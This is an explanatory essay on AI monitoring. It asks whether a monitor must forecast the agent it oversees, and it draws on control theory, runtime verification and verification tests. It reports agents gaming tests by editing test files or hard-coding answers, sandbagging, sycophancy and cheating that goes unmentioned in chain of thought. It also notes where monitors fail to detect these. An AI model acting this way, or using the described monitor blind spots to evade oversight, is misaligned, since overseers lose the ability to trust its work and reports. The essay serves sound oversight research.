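# Must an AI monitor be able to predict the system it oversees?

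## What an AI monitor does, and four things it might have to predict

An AI monitor reads evidence about another AI system and reports whether that system's behaviour has some property, such as being deceptive or destructive. Most monitors are themselves language models. Developers rely on them because AI agents now take far more actions than people can review, and some of those actions are hard to undo. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which the model calls tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

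Some researchers think a monitor needs a working model of the system it oversees, good enough to forecast what that system will do. Others think it only has to check what the system has done. Their disagreement looks larger than it is because they use "predict" for at least four different tasks.

The monitored system, called the agent, is typically a language model running in a loop. It receives a task, proposes a tool call such as a shell command or a file edit, reads the result and chooses the next step. The agent's policy maps each input x to a probability distribution over outputs, where π(a | x) is the probability of output a. The policy is defined with probabilities because an agent may act differently on two runs of the same task. The transcript is the visible record of a run, including its prompts, answers, tool calls and results.

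Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a function, is_prime, that returns true for prime numbers, but one of the supplied tests passes only if is_prime(7) returns false. Seven is prime, so no correct function can pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built hundreds of such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests to contradict the written specification. The right response is to report the faulty test, and an agent that gets it to pass has cheated. The agent could edit the test, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) labels test-oracle tampering, or add a line to the function that returns false whenever the input is 7, which is visible-test overfitting. Among the *ImpossibleBench* tasks with a single altered test, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of those made from real multi-file software projects and 2.9% of those made from self-contained programming problems.

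### What a monitor may see

The most restricted monitor sees only the agent's actions, which include its tool calls, their results and the final answer. For the is_prime agent, this is enough to establish that the test file changed. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes action-only monitoring as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient on its own. OpenAI's tests with Astra fit that description. They indicate that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. It could not detect deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, in the same way, because a poor result can look exactly the same whether the agent is holding back or trying.

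Many monitors therefore also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The is_prime agent might write that the test is wrong and that commenting it out will make the test suite pass, which would give a monitor much more information than the edit alone. Taylor and colleagues call the chain of thought the most informative monitoring signal at present, but say it is under significant pressure.

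A monitor with deeper access reads activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property such as deception from those numbers. Taylor and colleagues report that probes are entering production in some places, while more elaborate methods remain experimental. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the same report, adds that a monitor can watch messages between agents.

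Someone with access to the weights, the network's learned parameters, can do even more. They can compute any activation on any input, and can even build the monitor from the agent itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does this by training an extra "observer" role into the same model, so that the observer can use the computation that produced the agent's behaviour.

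All of these kinds of access let an overseer inspect the agent. Running the agent again is a separate ability, which does not require access to the weights. Resampling, which means running the agent repeatedly on the same input or an edited one, lets an overseer count how often a behaviour occurs instead of inferring the rate from a single transcript.

### Four predictions about one agent

The is_prime agent has failed the test twice. A monitor might face any of these questions about it:

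| Prediction | Question about the agent | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will it edit the test file in its next step? | The next step, or many runs from the same point |
| Property check | Did the edit it just made disable a test? | The file before and after |
| Counterfactual prediction | Would it have edited the test if the prompt had offered a way to report the fault? | Runs on the changed prompt |
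| Consequence prediction | If the edit stands, will faulty code reach users? | The later state of the software |

A forecast is an estimate of π(a | x) made before a exists. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting, marks the first openly unethical step in a run and gives the forecaster only the steps before it, whereas a judge working in hindsight gets the whole run. *SafetyDrift* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting whether an agent has violated safety from predicting whether it will do so in the next few steps. Randomness in the policy limits how accurate a forecast can be, however good the monitor is. If the policy leads to tampering in three runs out of ten, the best possible forecast is 0.3, and a monitor that raised the alarm every time would be wrong in seven runs out of ten.

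A property check judges an input and an output that already exist, so it need not include π. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, give the example of a one-line shell command that comments out line 22 of a test file. A program that compares the file before and after needs no theory of the agent to prove that the test changed, but it cannot prove why. In four of the runs that Bobadilla and colleagues classified as cheating, the benchmark's test file was already broken, and the agent's edit may have been a repair.

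Some properties are harder to check because their definitions refer to more than what is in the record. An agent sandbagged if it did worse than it would have done had it tried, so a monitor checking for sandbagging has to compare behaviour it has already observed with behaviour that never happened. Property checks therefore range from comparing two files to something very close to counterfactual prediction.

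Counterfactual prediction proper concerns π(a | x′), where x′ is an edited version of the input. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. Someone who knew that suggestive names can mislead the model could have predicted the drop. Edits can also change how often a model cheats. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and flag a task for human attention, its cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt. A monitor's skill at counterfactual prediction is therefore most useful when running the prompt would be too slow or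 too expensive, or when the overseer cannot rerun the agent.

Consequence prediction concerns how an action will affect the world. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) study "world models" that take the current context, a candidate action, a set of safety rules and a horizon h, and return a verdict on whether the future state is risky and which rules it would break. At h = 1 the verdict concerns the candidate action itself and doesn't depend on the agent's policy, but at h = 3 it concerns the action two steps later, which the agent hasn't chosen yet. A long-range prediction therefore includes a forecast of the agent's policy. Zhao and colleagues found that predictions of safety risks got substantially worse at longer horizons, and that using the predictions had mixed effects. On digital office tasks, the safety score of an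 agent built on Qwen3.5-27B fell from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100 when it received the predictions as advice, but rose to 85.1 when they could block its actions.

### Two senses of "predict"

Part of the dispute over prediction is about what the word means. In machine learning, a classifier "predicts" a label even when the label describes something that has already happened, as when a program predicts from a scan whether a tumour is present. Guan, Wang and colleagues use the word this way in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI study behind much current practice. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to "accurately predict" a specified property of an agent's actions. The property can be whether the agent will act harmfully, so a forecast would count, but the definition doesn't require one. One of their tests uses coding tasks that an agent cannot honestly complete. If the unit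 tests pass, the agent must have subverted them, and the monitor has to find the evidence. A monitor could do this perfectly without being able to estimate how often the agent cheats or forecast what it will do next.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* avoids the ambiguity by calling questions about what the agent will do "prospective" and questions about what it did "retrospective". A monitor that only has to answer retrospective questions may still answer them better if it has a good internal model of the agent's policy.

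### Counting a monitor's errors

Testing that idea requires a way to score monitors. Suppose a monitor reviews 100 runs of the is_prime agent, which tampered with the test in 10 of them. The monitor flags 8 of those 10, so its true positive rate is 0.8. It also flags 9 of the 90 honest runs, so its false positive rate is 0.1 and its true negative rate is 0.9. In total, it flags 17 runs and is correct about 8 of them.

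If the agent instead tampers in only 10 runs out of 1,000, the same two rates give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, so about one flag in thirteen is correct. The monitor is as good as before, but the behaviour is rarer. Guan and colleagues multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate because that product does not depend on how often the behaviour occurs. It is 0.72 in both cases, and a monitor that flipped a coin would score 0.25.

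Impossible tasks make the true positive rate easy to measure, because any run that passes must have cheated. Zhong and colleagues found that monitors built on two Claude models caught 86 to 89% of cheating on the self-contained problems, but only 42 to 65% on the multi-file ones. The false positive rate was harder to measure. They ran the monitors on solvable tasks, read some of the flagged runs, and found that most of these did involve cheating. The flag rate on solvable tasks was therefore only an upper bound on the false positive rate.

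Both rates depend on where the developer sets the bar for a flag. Many monitors output a score, and a lower bar catches more cheating but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, does not depend on the choice of bar. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. For example, if three tampered runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest runs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of a tampered and an honest run. The tampered run scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

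Even with a high AUROC, a developer may have to choose between false alarms and missed tampering. In the same example, a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm misses one tampered run in three. This trade-off also matters when comparing published averages, such as the 0.907 that *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports for its observer and the 0.828 for an outside model reading the same transcripts.

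### Modelling the agent or checking its work

People who see oversight as modelling the agent point to what transcripts leave out. Deception and sycophancy often leave no overt trace in the text, which is the reason *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* gives for building a monitor that shares the agent's weights. A monitor that waits for an obvious violation may also be too late to prevent harm. *SafetyDrift* describes an agent that looks up customer records, reads emails containing personal details, saves them to a file and then, as instructed, sends a summary to the team through an external email service. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak data. Overseers also want to know things that no single run contains, such as the situations in which a model would sandbag. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* takes this view furthest, with a plan to train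 a model to predict the results of experiments on the agent.

People who see oversight as checking the agent's work reply that a monitor can inspect the work directly, whereas a forecast may be wrong. For example, it can check whether a test file changed. A monitor that relies on such checks does not have to be rebuilt each time the developer replaces the agent, and it does not need to anticipate a system that may be cleverer than it is. It can also step in before an action takes effect, by inspecting the action after the agent has chosen it and before the computer executes it. Bobadilla and colleagues built a version of this that refuses to run a shell command until the agent has declared what kind of act it is and why, and then compares the declaration with what changed on disk. In a stricter mode, it also blocks a command that the agent has declared read-only but that contains an editing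 operation.

Their results support the checking position less firmly than the headline figure suggests. The records exposed 44 of 49 cheating runs, but in all 44 the agent had stated the cheat in its declared reason. The automatic comparison caught a false declaration in only 3. Checking worked because these agents were candid, and a less candid agent would have given the software much less evidence.

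So the two sides differ most over how much evidence an agent's record will hold. The experts UK AISI interviewed disagreed on a version of this question, namely whether monitoring actions, backed by measures such as blocking or rolling back suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm. The institute's own tests give some reason for doubt, because every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, often without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

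## When theory says a monitor needs a model of the system

People who see oversight as modelling can cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, but its proof supports a much weaker claim than its title suggests. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that engineers had so far treated making a model as optional when designing a regulator, and set out to prove that it was compulsory. Their examples include an airport control tower and a brain. If the title were right in the everyday sense of "model", an AI monitor that could block or undo an agent's actions would need a model of the agent.

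### The good regulator theorem

The set-up has three variables: the system's state S, the regulator's response R, and the outcome Z = ψ(R, S), where ψ is a fixed rule. Each state occurs with a fixed probability p(S). A regulator is a table of conditional probabilities p(R | S), which give how often it makes each response in each state.

The is_prime agent from the previous section fits this scheme. S is what the agent did about the faulty test, R is what the monitor did in return, and Z is the condition of the software afterwards. With three of each, ψ might look like this:

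| Monitor's response | Agent reports the fault | Agent edits the test file | Agent hard-codes the answer for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Clean | Altered test | Hard-coded answer |
| Restore the test file | Clean | Clean | Hard-coded answer |
| Remove hard-coded answers | Clean | Altered test | Clean |

Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z). Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out more evenly. They chose it because it works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

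Suppose the agent's three behaviours are equally likely. The monitor allows honest reports and removes hard-coded answers, but when the test file has changed, it is equally likely to restore the file or look for hard-coded answers. The software ends up clean with probability 5/6 and with an altered test with probability 1/6, so the entropy of this outcome is about 0.65 bits.

The proof shows why no optimal regulator tosses a coin like that:

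1. Assume that an optimal regulator sometimes makes two different responses in the same state, and that they lead to different outcomes.
2. Move a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' overall probabilities more unequal.
3. Entropy falls whenever two probabilities become more unequal while their sum stays the same. The altered regulator therefore has lower entropy than the optimal one, which is a contradiction. In the example, always restoring the file brings the entropy from 0.65 to 0.
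4. So in any given state, all the responses an optimal regulator ever makes lead to the same outcome. When the agent reports the fault, for instance, all three responses leave the software clean, and a monitor could choose among them at random without doing any harm.
5. Conant and Ashby count such harmless randomness as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator makes exactly one response in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

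In the theorem, "model" means only the function h, so even a rule that blocks any bad action it detects qualifies as a model. For the table above, h could restore the file if the test changed, remove the hard-coded answer if there is one, and allow anything else. These rules respond to what the agent has already done. They contain no estimate of how often the agent cheats, and they would be the same whether it cheated in one run out of ten or nine out of ten.

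A fourth response, rejecting all of the agent's changes, would leave the software clean in every column. A monitor that always responds this way is optimal and deterministic, so it too is a "model" of the agent, even though its response carries no information about what the agent did.

Conant and Ashby also argue for acting early, separately from their theorem. They describe a cow whose brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when its blood cools. This reflex starts only after some cooling has happened, so it can never completely remove the variation in blood temperature. Sensors in the skin register cold air before the blood cools, and a regulator that responds to the cause in this way can in principle be perfect. An AI monitor that inspects each command before the computer executes it already responds to the cause, without needing a forecast.

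### Criticisms and repairs

Mathematicians and alignment researchers have criticized the paper harshly. John Baez, a mathematical physicist, got stuck on its nonstandard notation and complained that it never clearly states the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading of any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen.

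Wentworth's main objections concern what the regulator can see and what counts as a model. The paper begins with a regulator that receives information about disturbances, but the proof uses p(R | S), which gives the regulator the system's exact state. A regulator that merely copied S to its output would then count as a model of S. Wentworth concludes that the proof shows that an optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves *as if* it had worked out the system's state and then responded to it, but the proof doesn't require the regulator to do this internally.

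Low entropy is also an odd definition of success because it rewards consistent outcomes whether or not they are good. A monitor that corrupted the test file in every run would score zero, the best possible score. Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility, which lets the designer specify which outcomes are better. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) later showed that a version of the result holds with entropy and a regulator that observes only part of the system. That version also describes only the regulator's inputs and outputs. In the comments, a reader replied that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything.

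Wentworth also proved a stronger result, in which the regulator really does have to store a model. Information arrives in two batches, X and then Y. The regulator reads X, keeps a summary M, and then reads Y, which determines what kind of decision it faces. Its response can depend only on M and Y. Under four conditions, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probability of each system state given the first batch:

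- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- It has to carry information from an earlier batch into a later decision.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- Y can pose enough different decisions that any two different probability distributions would call for different choices in at least one of them.

An invented example shows the effect of the last condition. A monitor reads the first half of a run, writes a short note and discards the rest. The first half can be A, B, C or D, which imply probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 that the agent has cheated. The monitor then learns how harmful a false alarm would be, which sets the threshold for raising one. If the threshold is always 0.5, the note only has to separate D from the others, and one bit is enough. If the threshold may be either 0.25 or 0.5,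 the note must also separate A from B and C, but it still doesn't need to distinguish B from C. The note then records the probability of cheating and nothing else about the transcript, which makes it a model in a recognisable sense.

Many AI monitors can reread the whole transcript when they make a decision, so they don't face the bottleneck that forces a summary. A monitor's trained weights come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because training has to compress many examples before anyone knows which run the monitor will judge. But real monitors are neither optimal nor minimal, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. The required model also depends on what S is. If every later decision depends only on whether a file changed, the theorem requires only a model of the file. The monitor has to represent the agent's dispositions only if it will face decisions that depend on them.

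Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do not require a regulator to be optimal or simple. They call a regulator good if, from suitable starting points, it keeps itself and its environment within some acceptable set of states indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the environment states that can accompany it while regulation is working, and treat that list as the regulator's belief about its environment. They prove, for deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, that these beliefs update consistently as sensor readings arrive. Every good regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

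The model a monitor needs may be trivial. A doorstop has a single internal state, so the belief an observer assigns to it never changes. Assigning beliefs is more informative for a detective, whose beliefs change with the evidence as they follow clues and eliminate suspects. A read-only setting on the test file is an AI safeguard that resembles the doorstop. It prevents tampering in every run, and its state never varies with anything the agent does. Conant and Ashby inferred from their theorem that designers should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from theirs.

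### What one run can settle

The good regulator theorems start from the regulator and do not specify which facts about an agent it has to represent. Runtime verification, the checking of programs as they run, is a different branch of theory that starts from the property the monitor has to check. Its central question is which properties a monitor can ever reach a verdict on.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a monitor that reads a run one event at a time and returns "true", "false" or a question mark. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) identifies two rules that most definitions share. A verdict must rest on a finite part of the run, and the monitor can never take it back. A sound monitor may therefore return "false" only when every possible continuation would violate the property.

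A monitor that sees one edit can conclude that the property "the agent never edits the test file" is false, but it cannot confirm the property while the run continues. For "the agent eventually reports the fault", one report is enough to confirm the property, and the monitor cannot refute it while a report may still come. A monitor may never be able to confirm or refute some properties, however long it watches. Aceto and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a recovery event occur only a finite number of times. However many recoveries the monitor has seen, they might stop now or continue forever.

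Under a common definition, a property is monitorable if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some continuation of the run would show whether the property holds. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines a stricter kind of monitorability, in which every run gets a verdict after finitely many steps. "The agent's first command only reads files" meets this stricter definition. Some of this is easier with AI agents because their runs end. Once a run is over, a complete log with no edit to a file shows that the agent never edited it.

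A monitor can also use knowledge of the system to infer a fault it cannot observe. Bollig describes a system that normally emits the signal p forever. After a hidden error, it emits p once more and then r forever. The signal r is harmless in itself, but a monitor with a description of the system can infer from the first r that an error occurred. In a second system, p continues forever whether or not an error occurs, so no monitor can detect the error, however accurate its description of the system. In a third, r always follows an error eventually, but there is no upper limit on how long it takes.

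A model of the system helps to check even a single run if faulty and healthy runs leave different records. A run with sandbagging can leave the same record as a healthy one, which is why OpenAI could not detect sandbagging from actions alone.

### Properties that compare runs

A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs rather than of a single run. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) begins with a confidentiality rule under which a certain event, *a*, must occur at the same steps in every run of a program. If the steps differ, an outsider might learn something secret from the difference. No single run can break this rule, but a monitor can report a violation as soon as it has seen two runs with *a* at different steps.

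Rules that apply to all pairs of runs are the easier kind to monitor. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) shows that a "for all runs" rule is monitorable whenever some finite set of runs would break it, because those runs might still occur whatever the monitor has observed so far.

The trouble starts when a rule says that for every run *there exists* another one. Theorem 1 of Stucki and colleagues covers rules of this form:

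*For every run t there is a run t′ such that F holds between t and t′ at every step.*

Here F is a condition that compares the events at the same position in two runs. By the theorem, the rule is unmonitorable if and only if F is non-reflexive and serial. Non-reflexive means that F(v, v) is false for at least one event v, so a run is not always its own partner. Serial means that every event v has some v′ for which F(v, v′) is true, so observing a run by itself can never prove that it has no partner.

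In their example, F requires that a occurs in exactly one of the two runs. If 1 marks a step with a and 0 marks a step without it, the rule requires every run to have a mirror image, with the 1s and 0s swapped. A monitor might see two runs that begin 101 and 010, which mirror each other so far. The rule holds if the program can produce every possible sequence, but it fails if all the program's runs have a 1 at the fourth step, because then none has a mirror image. Both possibilities remain open after any finite number of runs, so the monitor can never return a verdict.

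The condition excludes reflexive F because every run could then be its own partner, and the rule would hold automatically. It requires F to be serial because otherwise some event could have no match, and a single run containing that event would refute the rule.

### Knowing which runs are possible

The impossibility depends on the monitor having to treat every sequence of events as something the program might do. Stucki and colleagues call this black-box monitoring. A gray-box monitor also has an approximate description of the runs the program can produce, and a white-box monitor has an exact one. AI researchers use these terms differently. In *The limits of black box evaluations*, black-box testing means examining a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box testing means examining its internals. A monitor that reads an agent's activations is white-box in the AI sense, but it could be black-box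 in the runtime verification sense if it has no information about what else the agent might do.

Stucki and colleagues show the value of this knowledge with a privacy rule called distributed data minimality, which says roughly that a program should not collect data it doesn't use. More exactly, for any input and any two of its values, there must be some setting of the other inputs at which switching between the two values changes the output.

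The function g(x, y) = x breaks the rule because it ignores y. A black-box monitor that observes g(1, 1) = 1 and g(1, 2) = 1 can tell that this change in y made no difference when x was 1, but it cannot rule out a difference for some other x. Because there are infinitely many inputs, it can never declare a violation. If the monitor is told that g always returns its first input, it can rule out a difference for every x, so these two runs are enough for a final verdict and the property becomes monitorable.

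The gain has limits. Stucki and colleagues prove that if a function obeys the rule and accepts infinitely many inputs, no finite set of runs can establish compliance, even when the monitor may consider only runs that the function can produce. Also, no algorithm can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do. Their monitor calls a program analyser while it runs and returns no verdict when the analyser is not precise enough.

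That analyser reasons from the program's code about what the program would output on untried inputs, so in the previous section's terms it makes counterfactual predictions. This is the clearest case in the theory where a monitor needs something like prediction, because the property compares what happened with what else could have happened.

### From programs to AI agents

Stucki and colleagues proved their theorems for formal models of programs. The distinction extends to AI agents only by analogy, and the main difference from those models is that an agent's policy is random. The distinction is still useful for sorting the behaviours that developers worry about.

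A monitor can tell from the log of one run that an agent deleted a file, because the log contains the command. Detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, also requires knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If an agent approves a flawed proof, the transcript shows the mistake but not whether the agent would have made it for a user who had expressed no opinion. Detecting deliberate underperformance requires the same kind of knowledge.

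An agent can give different answers to the same prompt, so two runs that differ only in the user's opinion don't settle the question for that proof. The overseer has to compare approval rates, which in the previous section's notation means finding π(a | x) − π(a | x′), where a is approval, x is the prompt with the user's opinion and x′ is the prompt without it. The overseer can estimate both terms by resampling, or have the monitor predict the one that nobody has observed.

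Suppose the overseer runs each prompt 20 times. The agent approves the proof in 14 runs when the user claims to be confident in it, and in 5 when the user expresses no opinion. The approval rates are 0.70 and 0.25, a difference of 0.45. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 0.14, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.17 to 0.73. The user's confidence almost certainly affects approval, but 20 runs per prompt are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

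Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. If the agent had approved the proof in 8 runs versus 5, the difference of 0.15 would have an interval from about −0.14 to 0.44, which is consistent with no sycophancy. The overseer would need about 150 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

Even the clear result describes the agent's policy, not any particular run. The agent approves the proof a quarter of the time without encouragement. If encouragement never makes approval less likely, about 5 of the 14 approvals would probably have happened anyway, and resampling cannot identify which 5. An overseer who wants to retrain the agent can use this result, but it gives only a probability that a particular answer was sycophantic.

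Underperformance is harder still, because evidence can refute the claim that an agent did its best but cannot confirm it. If the agent solves 9 of 20 hard problems after reading that a high score will lead its developers to retrain it, but 17 of 20 when the prompt leaves that out, the gap reveals the underperformance. If it solves 9 both times, it may be doing its best or holding back on both prompts. Like Bollig's monitor that sees only p, the overseer cannot tell which, and more runs of the same two prompts will not help.

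A prediction can replace one side of the comparison if it is accurate enough. Twenty runs of the neutral prompt estimate a true rate of 0.25 with a typical error of about 0.10. A monitor whose predictions of such rates are typically off by 0.10 therefore provides as much information as those 20 runs and makes them unnecessary. A monitor that is typically off by 0.30 provides about as much as two runs. The overseer can reduce the error of resampling by doing more runs, but this doesn't reduce the error of a biased predictor. Any interpretation of experiments on counterfactual questions has to consider that the overseer could resample instead.

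Resampling isn't always possible. The agent may belong to another company, or its developer may have withdrawn that version of the model. The situation may be impossible to recreate because a website has changed, another agent is no longer in the same state, or the other person in a negotiation remembers the first attempt. Resampling can still work when an action can't be undone, since an overseer can pause the agent before a payment goes through, sample its next action 20 times and execute none of them. But this only works for a single decision, not for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, where each step depends on the real results of the one before.

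Cost and time rule out repeated runs for long tasks. Running a one-line question 40 times costs almost nothing, but running a day-long task 40 times is not feasible for routine monitoring. Rare behaviour is expensive to measure even when each run is cheap, because it takes so many runs. If an agent misbehaves in none of 20 runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an incident.

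Resampling also requires choosing the edited prompt x′. An overseer who suspects sycophancy knows to remove the user's opinion. But an overseer who suspects only that something in a long prompt is making the agent underperform has thousands of possible edits to try, and must run the agent enough times on each to measure a rate. Even a rough model of the agent could help a monitor pick out the few edits most likely to matter, and reruns could then measure their effects.

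## Checking what the agent did, from its actions and its reasoning

For some tasks, an overseer can check whether an agent's answer is right with a small fraction of the work needed to produce it, and without knowing anything about the agent. These tasks are the strongest evidence for the view that checking is enough.

### Freivalds' test

The standard example is a test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a developer gives an agent two matrices, A and B, each a grid of numbers with n rows and n columns. The agent returns a third matrix, C, as their product. The overseer could multiply A by B and compare, but that would mean redoing all the work. Freivalds' test is cheaper:

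1. Pick a random vector r, a list of n entries that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result. This gives ABr without computing AB.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two results differ, C is wrong. If they match, repeat with a new r.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The true product AB has rows (4, 2) and (10, 4), but the agent returns C with rows (4, 2) and (10, 5). If r is (1, 0), ABr and Cr are both (4, 10), so the test misses the error. If r is (0, 1), ABr is (2, 4) but Cr is (2, 5), so the test catches it.

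Each round catches a wrong answer at least half the time, as Rao (2024) proves in *Lecture 13*. If C is wrong, the matrix of errors, D = AB − C, has a non-zero entry, say in row i and column j. The test can miss the error only if row i of D multiplied by r is zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of its j-th entry makes this product zero, and the random choice picks that value with probability at most 1/2.

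Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the test needs three matrix-vector products of a million multiplications each, so 20 rounds take 60 million, or 6% as many. The test never rejects a correct C, and the probability that a wrong one passes all 20 rounds is at most (1/2)²⁰, just under one in a million.

Faster multiplication methods narrow this gap but cannot close it. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the best possible method takes about n^2.25 operations for very large matrices, while a round of Freivalds' test takes about n². *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result. Many researchers had expected multiplying to be almost as fast as checking.

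The test uses only A, B and C, so it works equally well whether C came from a mathematician, a faulty chip or an AI agent trying to deceive. A proof checker such as Lean has the same advantage, because it checks the steps of a proof regardless of who wrote them. The error bound holds for every wrong C, so a more capable agent has no better chance of getting one through. The overseer doesn't have to predict the agent, but it must choose r after the agent has committed to its answer. An agent that knew r in advance could confine its errors to the columns where r is 0 and pass every time.

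### The Simplex architecture

Few agent actions can be tested this well. Control engineers have long had the same problem with complex software in aircraft and other machines, and one of their solutions is to stop checking whether a command is correct.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast, complicated one. They can still use the fast program if they let it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change them, and then check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

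A steering command usually has no equivalent of that final pass. Sha argues that it is still safe to execute a command that may be wrong, as long as the machine will be in a recoverable state afterwards. The Simplex architecture applies this rule with three components. A complex, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a simple backup controller can take over. A safety monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software is meant to stay within the limits that a simpler controller, derived from the 747's, could handle.

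Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such monitors around neural networks controlling two machines, a pendulum that has to balance upright and a small rover. From the pendulum's equations of motion, they calculated a region of positions and speeds from which the backup is certain to restore its balance. The monitor uses the boundary of that region to decide when to switch to the backup. Equations that cover everything a rover might run into are hard to write, so for the rover they used a cruder safety envelope, which can set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

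The backup does not have to be trustworthy either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let both controllers be neural networks or anything else, and put the burden on the monitor:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands that starts with this one and ends somewhere safe. For a group of aircraft, the sequence might end with all of them flying in circles that do not cross.
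3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and can repeat the last command safely forever, the monitor stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The machine executes the first command of whichever sequence is in store.

They prove that if the monitor starts with a safe sequence and accepts only safe ones, the machine stays safe whatever either controller proposes. The monitor always has a plan it has already checked. In one simulation, imperfect neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two of the aircraft collided without the monitor, but with it they all stayed 1,500 feet apart.

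To make predictions, these monitors need an accurate model of the plant (the physical machine under control), but not of the complex controller. Predicting consequences several steps ahead normally involves forecasting the agent's policy, as the first section noted. Simplex avoids this by predicting what would happen if the agent made one more move and the backup then took over. The monitor has the backup plan, so its prediction doesn't depend on what the agent would have done next.

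A monitor could apply the same question to each command from an AI agent: if the agent stopped after this command, could the overseer put everything right? If the agent that has to write is_prime edits a test file, the edit can be undone if the developer has a copy of the original. But if an agent emails customer records to an outside address, the overseer can't undo the disclosure, regardless of the agent's reasons or what it was going to do next.

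However, *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such methods to language-model agents as an open question. Physics supplies an accurate model of a pendulum, but nobody has an accurate model of what a customer will do after reading an email. Stopping is not always safe, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Safety alone is also easy to achieve. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor that rejects every new command satisfies their theorem. A monitor that blocked every irreversible action would be nearly as unhelpful for an agent whose job includes making payments.

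### Where checks run out

Freivalds' test is sound, takes little computation and cannot be gamed. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires roughly the same of any verifier: whether it accepts a claim must depend on whether the claim is true, checking must take far less computation than producing a candidate answer, and an agent trained against it must not be able to systematically win approval for false claims. According to the paper, only proof checking, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three requirements. Other domains use human raters, learned reward models and language-model judges, which fail the third requirement when an agent is optimised against them strongly enough.

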